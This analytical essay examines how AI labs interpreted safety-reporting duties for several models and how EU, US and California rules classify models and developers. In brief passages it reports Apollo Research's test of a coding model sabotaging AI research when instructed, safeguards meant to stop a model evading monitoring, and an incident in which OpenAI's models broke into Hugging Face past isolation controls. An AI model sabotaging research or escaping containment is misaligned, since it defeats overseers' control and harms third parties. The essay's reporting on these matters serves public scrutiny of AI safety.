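OpenAI was probably right that GPT-4.1 was not especially dangerous. The company found that o3 did not reach High capability in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, and GPT-4.1, which is no more capable overall, is unlikely to have done so. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT*, Heidecke also said that GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o on standard safety evaluations. This is weaker evidence, because such evaluations usually check how a model responds to prohibited requests, not how much harm it could do.

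It is also unclear when a changed model becomes a new one. When OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, it said it had gradually built many of that model's improvements into the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. ChatGPT users therefore got some of the same improvements in a model still called GPT-4o.

OpenAI's framework partly deals with this problem by covering any "new or updated deployment" with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. That is a better test than a model's name or whether someone calls it "frontier". But the company's Safety Advisory Group decides the doubtful cases, and OpenAI has not published a decision about GPT-4.1. Its main concession to the critics was a Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page where it promised to post test results more often.

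### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the meaning of "deployment"

In July 2023, Google and other companies voluntarily pledged at the White House to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Fortune (2025) judged that the pledge almost certainly covered Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google would have had trouble denying this because, at the launch in late March 2025, it said the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

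Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" (*Google Unveils Gemini 2.5*) and had published no safety report for it when Fortune raised the issue on 9 April. Google published the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after the date in the first version's label, 03-25.

A Google spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had broken its commitments, and that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version was fully available. This matched Google's general practice of publishing technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, as Gülen (2025) reports in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*.

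The pledge was about public releases, and a model that the public can use has been released in the ordinary sense of the word, even if its maker calls it experimental. General availability is a commercial milestone that Google sets, so if the report can wait until then, the company can postpone it for as long as it likes while people use the model.

Google has a reasonable argument for waiting to publish the full report, because early versions change quickly and a long document about one of them could be out of date within weeks. That doesn't explain why there was no short report at launch, since Google published one while the model was still in "preview".

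Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology called Google's six-page model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager" and saw it as part of a race to the bottom on safety and transparency. The missing details were important because the model reached Google's alert threshold for cyberattacks.

Google updated the card on 9 May, 45 days after the date in the first version's label. The updated card, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025), explicitly covers both the original experimental version and a newer one labelled 05-06. Google planned only one technical report for each model family, so an improved version does not count as a new model that needs its own full report, even if its abilities have changed.

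Google published more information after the criticism but didn't accept that it had been late. No regulator could settle the matter, because the pledge was voluntary.

### Grok 4 and the missing rule

Elon Musk presented xAI's Grok 4 on the night of 9 July 2025, and the company claimed top benchmark scores for it, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* that there was still no system card a week later.

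The best-known complaints came from researchers at two competitors. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic, who called the launch "reckless" because xAI had not documented any safety testing. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said AI companies customarily publish such documentation, naming Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek.

The custom of publishing model cards was weaker than Barak suggested. His employer, OpenAI, had released GPT-4.1 without one three months earlier, and Google had published one weeks late. A custom is also hard to enforce. In February 2025 xAI published a draft risk policy and said it would update it within three months, but it had not done so when Grok 4 came out.

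xAI does not appear to have argued that Grok 4 was not a frontier model or that the launch was not a deployment. Nor could it easily have done so while advertising the model as the best in the world. The dispute was therefore about whether xAI should have published anything, and the lack of a report left outsiders unable to tell whether the company had tested for dangerous capabilities at all.

By 2026 xAI was publishing system cards. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) covers weapons, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation under the company's own safety framework. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training compute exceeded the threshold in California's SB 53, so xAI would probably be breaking the law if it released that model today without any documentation.

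### GPT-5.3-Codex: one condition or two?

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as High in cybersecurity. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the model "hits" that level, Fortune (2026) reported the same day.

For models that are High in cybersecurity, OpenAI's framework requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for about five months, but the monitoring checked what a model had done only afterwards. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company conceded that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. (A Safeguards Report is the document in which it has to show that its protections are good enough.)

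OpenAI argued that it didn't need those safeguards yet. In a note in the card, it said it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous. It had intended to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The two readings are:

Critics: High in cybersecurity → safeguards required

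OpenAI: High in cybersecurity *and* long-range autonomy → safeguards required

In the framework, the phrase "in conjunction with" appears in a column that describes the danger of a model getting around OpenAI's monitoring. The next column lists the required safeguards and doesn't mention autonomy.

Other parts of the framework make OpenAI's reading less plausible. In a separate table, the company says it might respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in *any* tracked category. If autonomy were always necessary, the special requirement for cybersecurity would add very little. The framework also lists "lack of autonomous capability" as a claim OpenAI can make to show that its safeguards are sufficient. This suggests that the company should argue the point in a Safeguards Report rather than use it as a reason to skip one.

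These arguments don't prove what OpenAI meant, since it described the response to autonomy only as potential. But long before the dispute, at least one outside reader understood the text as the critics did. The April 2025 critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* discussed this safeguard without mentioning a second condition.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its published framework and therefore violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" with the law and that the model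 had gone through its full testing and governance process.

### Was the model autonomous?

Even on OpenAI's reading, its position depended on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy. OpenAI said that the model had not shown this ability in testing and that its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. It also admitted that it had no robust test for the ability and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

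Some other evidence in the system card supports OpenAI. The security company Irregular gave the model multi-stage hacking scenarios that required planning and recovery from errors, and the model solved none of them.

But the model completed 12 of 15 scenarios on OpenAI's own simulated networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that these results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's CAISI found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave it an average score of 0.88 out of 1 for sabotaging AI research when told to, up from 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo used short tasks, so the result isn't evidence of long-range autonomy. But Apollo warned that such gains could weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model cannot do, and OpenAI's argument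 here relied partly on what the model could not do.

OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but for autonomy, where its tests were worse, it treated the lack of clear evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been as cautious about autonomy, it would probably have had to apply them even on its own reading.

### No public ruling

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. As of early December 2026, the complaint appears to have led to no public ruling or settlement. Any fine would be small for OpenAI, but a decision on how to interpret an unclear framework would affect every large developer.

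A similar complaint might be harder to bring now, because the commitments in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework are so loose that it would be difficult to show the company had broken them. OpenAI names that document, not the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. In the section on safety measures, OpenAI promises "appropriate" steps to reduce risks to acceptable levels. It also describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory.

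The same safeguard came up again in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported on 25 July that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The incident was close to the danger OpenAI had described in its framework, since the models got past controls meant to isolate them. It makes a narrow reading of the requirement look much less safe, although it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex could have done the same five months earlier.

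The break-in did not lead to a ruling on the wording either, because it fell outside SB 53's reporting and enforcement rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

### Telling gaming from ambiguity

A company games a rule when it chooses a label or an interpretation to avoid a duty. To outsiders, this can look like an honest disagreement about unclear wording or an ordinary decision about what to call a product. The best evidence for telling them apart would be a dated record of how the company understood the rule before it knew which reading would help it.

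OpenAI may have a record of how it decided to classify GPT-5.3-Codex. Its framework says that the company will document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and that employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if the record showed that the group discussed an autonomy condition in 2025, while the critics' account would be if the condition first came up after the model had passed the cyber thresholds. OpenAI has not published any such records, though an investigation or a whistleblower could make them public.

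The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI had time to clarify the text, because it had predicted in its November 2025 *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* system card that its models would reach High in cybersecurity "in the near future". In February it promised to make the condition explicit in later versions of the framework, but it did not appear to have published a new version by August.

On the other hand, if OpenAI had wanted to avoid the safeguards, it could more easily have added the autonomy condition to its framework before the release, because SB 53 lets developers weaken their own frameworks. OpenAI itself also drew attention to the problem in the system card. Carelessness may be the best explanation. Perhaps nobody checked the requirement for internal use until the model was nearly ready. A careless breach could still violate SB 53.

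The evidence on GPT-4.1 does not include a definition of "frontier model" that OpenAI wrote before the release, or an internal decision applying one. The comparison with GPT-4.5 suggests that the company was inconsistent, which is a bad sign but does not prove a motive. It would also help to know whether OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4.1. If it did and the results were unremarkable, it gained little by withholding them, but if it ran no tests, classifying the model as not frontier saved it that work.

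Google's "experimental" label looks more like ordinary product naming, because the company generally reported on models only after that stage. But a consistent practice can still defeat the purpose of a pledge. The most useful facts would be how many people used Gemini 2.5 Pro before 16 April and whether Google had finished its safety tests before they got access. If it had, Google was late in telling the public about the tests. If it had not, the label allowed Google to release a model it had not finished checking, which is much worse.

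The distinction hardly applies to Grok 4, because there is no interpretation to assess. The useful evidence would be xAI's test results from before 9 July, if it had any.

Outsiders will rarely get evidence of a company's motives, but rules can be written to depend on it less. A duty to report could begin on the day anyone outside the company can use a model, whatever the product is called. A framework could also require the stricter safeguard whenever its wording is unclear, until the company publishes a correction. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to apply the stricter safeguard to its internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex until it corrected the unclear wording.

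## Five models under every rule

One model can have several labels even when nobody disputes the wording of the rules, because the rules test for different things. The table below applies six tests to five models, as of early December 2026.

Llama 3.1 405B (trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) and DeepSeek-V3 (about 3.3 × 10^24) are real models whose weights anyone can download. The other three are hypothetical. The transcription model took 10^24 FLOP to train and can only turn speech into text. The fine-tuned Llama is a version of Llama 3.1 405B that another company trained further, with a tenth of the original compute, and kept private. The "2026 model" matches the best models on the market but took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Its developer has billions of dollars in annual revenue and doesn't release the model's weights.

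The EU columns show the results if all five models are available in the EU. For the fine-tuned Llama, they show whether the company that fine-tuned it takes on a provider's duties. The 2023 column uses the executive order's interim compute figures, as if President Trump had not revoked it. A company's safety policy covers only its own models, so the last column shows whether each model would reach OpenAI's High level in any field if OpenAI had made it.

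| Model | EU general-purpose | EU systemic risk | 2023 order | 2026 order | SB 53 frontier model | OpenAI's High level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | In | Presumed in | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| DeepSeek-V3 | In | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Transcription model | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Fine-tuned Llama | Out | Out | Out | Cannot be known | Out | Cannot be known |
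| 2026 model | In | In | Out | Cannot be known | Out | Cannot be known |

None of the five is a frontier model under California's SB 53, partly because of which models were chosen. xAI's Grok 4, one of three models that CSIS lists above 10^26, would exceed the thresholds in both SB 53 and the 2023 order.

The 2026 model is "in" the EU's upper tier, rather than "presumed in", because matching the most advanced models is enough by itself to qualify. Its developer could not make the usual rebuttal that the model is less capable than expected for its compute.

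None of the rules covers the transcription model, but the reasons differ. If it had been trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the 2023 order would have covered it, because the order's interim threshold applied to "any model", but California's SB 53 still would not, because it covers only foundation models, which must be designed for general output.

### The two open models

Llama 3.1 405B is well behind the best models of late 2026, so Meta could try to rebut the EU's presumption. Timing may help, because the European Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. Meta released the model before August 2025 and has until August 2027 to comply. If Meta has not yet notified the Commission, its case gets stronger the longer it waits. But the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, and Llama's compute is nearly four times as high.

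If Meta succeeded, the model would drop to the lower tier but probably wouldn't get that tier's open-source exemptions. Meta's licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, and under the Commission's guidelines a licence with restrictions based on the number of users doesn't qualify.

DeepSeek-V3 is in the lower tier because its training compute is 33 times that tier's threshold. It doesn't matter that DeepSeek did much of the training in low-precision arithmetic, since the Commission counts every operation equally. DeepSeek also has until August 2027, and the later deadline covers the model's whole lifecycle. The Commission treats a developer's further training as part of the same lifecycle, so an improved version of V3 released in 2026 would apparently have the same deadline. The extra training would still count toward the systemic-risk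 threshold, which V3 would reach after another:

10^25 − 3.3 × 10^24 = 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about twice the compute DeepSeek used originally.

OpenAI has not classified either model, so the "out" in the OpenAI column is an inference for both. OpenAI found that its o3 model, which is newer and considerably more capable than both, did not reach High in any field.

### The fine-tuned Llama

The company that fine-tuned Llama used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the original model's training compute. This is below the one-third criterion, so the company doesn't become a provider under EU rules. If Meta had kept its compute secret and the company couldn't estimate it, the fallback threshold of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would have applied, and the company would have exceeded it.

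Somebody would have to test the fine-tuned Llama to find out whether it reaches OpenAI's High level, because compute is a poor guide to that. A company that used all 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to teach the model to find software flaws might get a dangerous hacking tool, while one that used it all for customer service training probably wouldn't.

### What the public can't find out

The 2026 order's column lists Llama and DeepSeek-V3 as "out" based on press accounts that the White House framework covers only closed models. Axios reports that the framework explicitly leaves open models unrestricted after release. The framework also applies only before release, and both models came out in 2024. DeepSeek is an especially poor fit because the framework relies on companies wanting good relations with the US government. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was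 never going to be the right tool" for leading Chinese models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

The 2026 order doesn't cover the transcription model. The order's threshold is classified, but a model that only transcribes speech can't break into computers, so it would fall below the threshold wherever it was set.

The public has too little information to tell whether the Trump administration's framework covers the 2026 model. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

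Even the companies that attended the briefing may not know. Axios reports that officials did not let them scan or photograph the final document, so they are largely relying on memory. One source summed up the definition as the government telling developers "you know what I mean". A developer can ask the government about a particular model, but nobody has to publish the answer.

The company column is easier to fill in because developers often publish their findings. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. It could have given the same rating to a model trained with any amount of compute. If the 2026 model's developer published a similar assessment, outsiders could at least see its conclusion and some of its evidence.

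### A frontier developer without a frontier model

The SB 53 column classifies models, but the law also classifies companies. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model or started to. Nothing in the definition removes the label if the company retires that model or switches to smaller ones. If the 2026 model's developer trained an earlier model with 2 × 10^26 operations, it is still a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

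Most of the law's duties apply only to frontier models, so they lapse for the 2026 model:

| Duty of a large frontier developer | Does it cover the 2026 model? |
|---|---|
| Include the model in the published safety framework | No |
| Publish a transparency report at release, with summaries of risk assessments | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No, but the law encourages it |
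| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk from the model | No |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes |
| Run an anonymous reporting channel for safety staff | Yes |

The company must still have a framework for its frontier models and can choose to include smaller ones. It is unclear whether the Attorney General could enforce a promise about a smaller model. The law lets the state penalise a company for breaching its own framework, but it defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk, which it defines as coming from frontier models.

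The staff protections still apply because they are in a separate part of the law, which covers any foundation model that a frontier developer makes. That part also defines a critical safety incident more broadly, to include a theft of model weights that causes only property damage. A safety employee could therefore warn the Attorney General about a danger from the 2026 model that the company has no duty to report. If the company had never started training a model above 10^26 operations, even these protections would not apply, whatever its revenue.

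Distillation could widen the gap. Suppose the company keeps a teacher model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for internal use, distils the 2026 model from it, and sells only the 2026 model. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a frontier model, which means making it available to a third party. The company doesn't have to publish a report on the teacher, a frontier model it never deploys, or on the 2026 model, which it deploys but which isn't a frontier model.

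It would still have to cover the teacher in its framework and send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using that model internally. But these summaries are exempt from California's public records law. EU rules might reach further, because the Commission counts a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product the company provides to others.

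The reverse also seems possible, with a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with a tenth as much:

9.5 × 10^25 × 1.1 ≈ 1.05 × 10^26 operations

The result appears to be a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute on its own to be a frontier developer. Unless one of them qualifies because of another model, nobody has duties for this model.

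### Five differences between the rules

| Rule | What is measured | Who measures it | Can the result be contested? | Model or company? | How the test is updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose | Generality, with 10^23 FLOP and type of output as indicators | Developer | Yes, by arguing from the Act's definition | Model | Commission revises its guidelines |
| EU systemic risk | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; also impact | Developer, or the Commission | Yes, through a set procedure | Model | Commission adopts a delegated act |
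| 2023 order | Training compute; cluster speed | Developer or cluster owner | No procedure in the order | Model, plus computing clusters | Commerce Department sets new conditions |
| 2026 order | Cyber capabilities | NSA director | No enforceable right | Model | Agencies revise a classified test |
| SB 53 | Training compute; revenue | Developer | Only in court | Both | Legislature amends the law |
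| OpenAI's framework | Dangerous capabilities in three fields | OpenAI | No outside appeal | Model | OpenAI revises its framework |

Where developers measure their own compute, the permitted error can matter as much as the threshold. The European Commission allows a margin of 30 percent, while SB 53 gives no margin or method. If the developer of the 2026 model estimated its compute at 8.5 × 10^25 operations with the EU's margin of error, the true figure could be as high as:

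8.5 × 10^25 × 1.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 operations

The model would then be a frontier model that its developer had honestly classified as not being one.

The 2026 order takes the decision away from the developer and gives it to the NSA director. But Axios reports that the framework's review process involves various officials rather than a single office, so it's less clear who in the government decides. The decision and the review may be separate steps, since the government could designate a model first and then have several agencies examine it.

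The EU gives developers the best chance to contest their classification. The Commission must give reasons for rejecting a developer's case for leaving the systemic-risk tier, and must first let the developer see the Commission's file. Companies that build products on a model can formally complain that its provider has broken the Act's rules, so a dispute over classification could start with a customer. Under the 2026 order, developers have no enforceable right to challenge a designation, but they can decline to take part.

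California has no procedure for deciding a model's status in advance. A company that thinks its model is below the 10^26 threshold doesn't file anything, and only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties. An employee who sues over retaliation might also bring the question to court. The law's protections against retaliation apply only to frontier developers, so a judge might have to decide whether the company had ever trained a model above the threshold.

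Whether a rule classifies models or companies affects what a developer can avoid by training smaller models. Under SB 53, the developer can avoid most duties for each new model but not the staff protections. In the EU, training with less compute removes the presumption, but the Commission can still designate the model. Under OpenAI's framework, training a smaller model gives no such advantage, because a model with the same dangerous abilities reaches the same level.

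Some rules are also easier to correct than others. Euronews (2025) reported that CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained in November 2025 that the proposed amendments to the AI Act did not raise an "outdated" compute threshold. Raising it to 10^26 would remove the presumption for Llama 3.1 405B, which makes sense for a model that old, but also for the 2026 model, whose developer would then no longer have to notify the Commission.

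Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes that would make "frontier model" apply to models at the frontier of AI development. The 2026 model is at the frontier but falls outside the definition, which is the kind of mismatch the department is supposed to find. But SB 53 also requires the department to align with any definition in federal law, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes. If Congress adopted a 10^26 threshold, the department would have to weigh it against the evidence that it excludes leading models.

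The White House can change its framework without telling the public. In August, officials told companies that the White House was considering adding open-weight models, according to the Daily Signal (2026). If it did, a new open model would move from "out" to "cannot be known". Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would probably stay out, because the review happens before release and both models have already been released.
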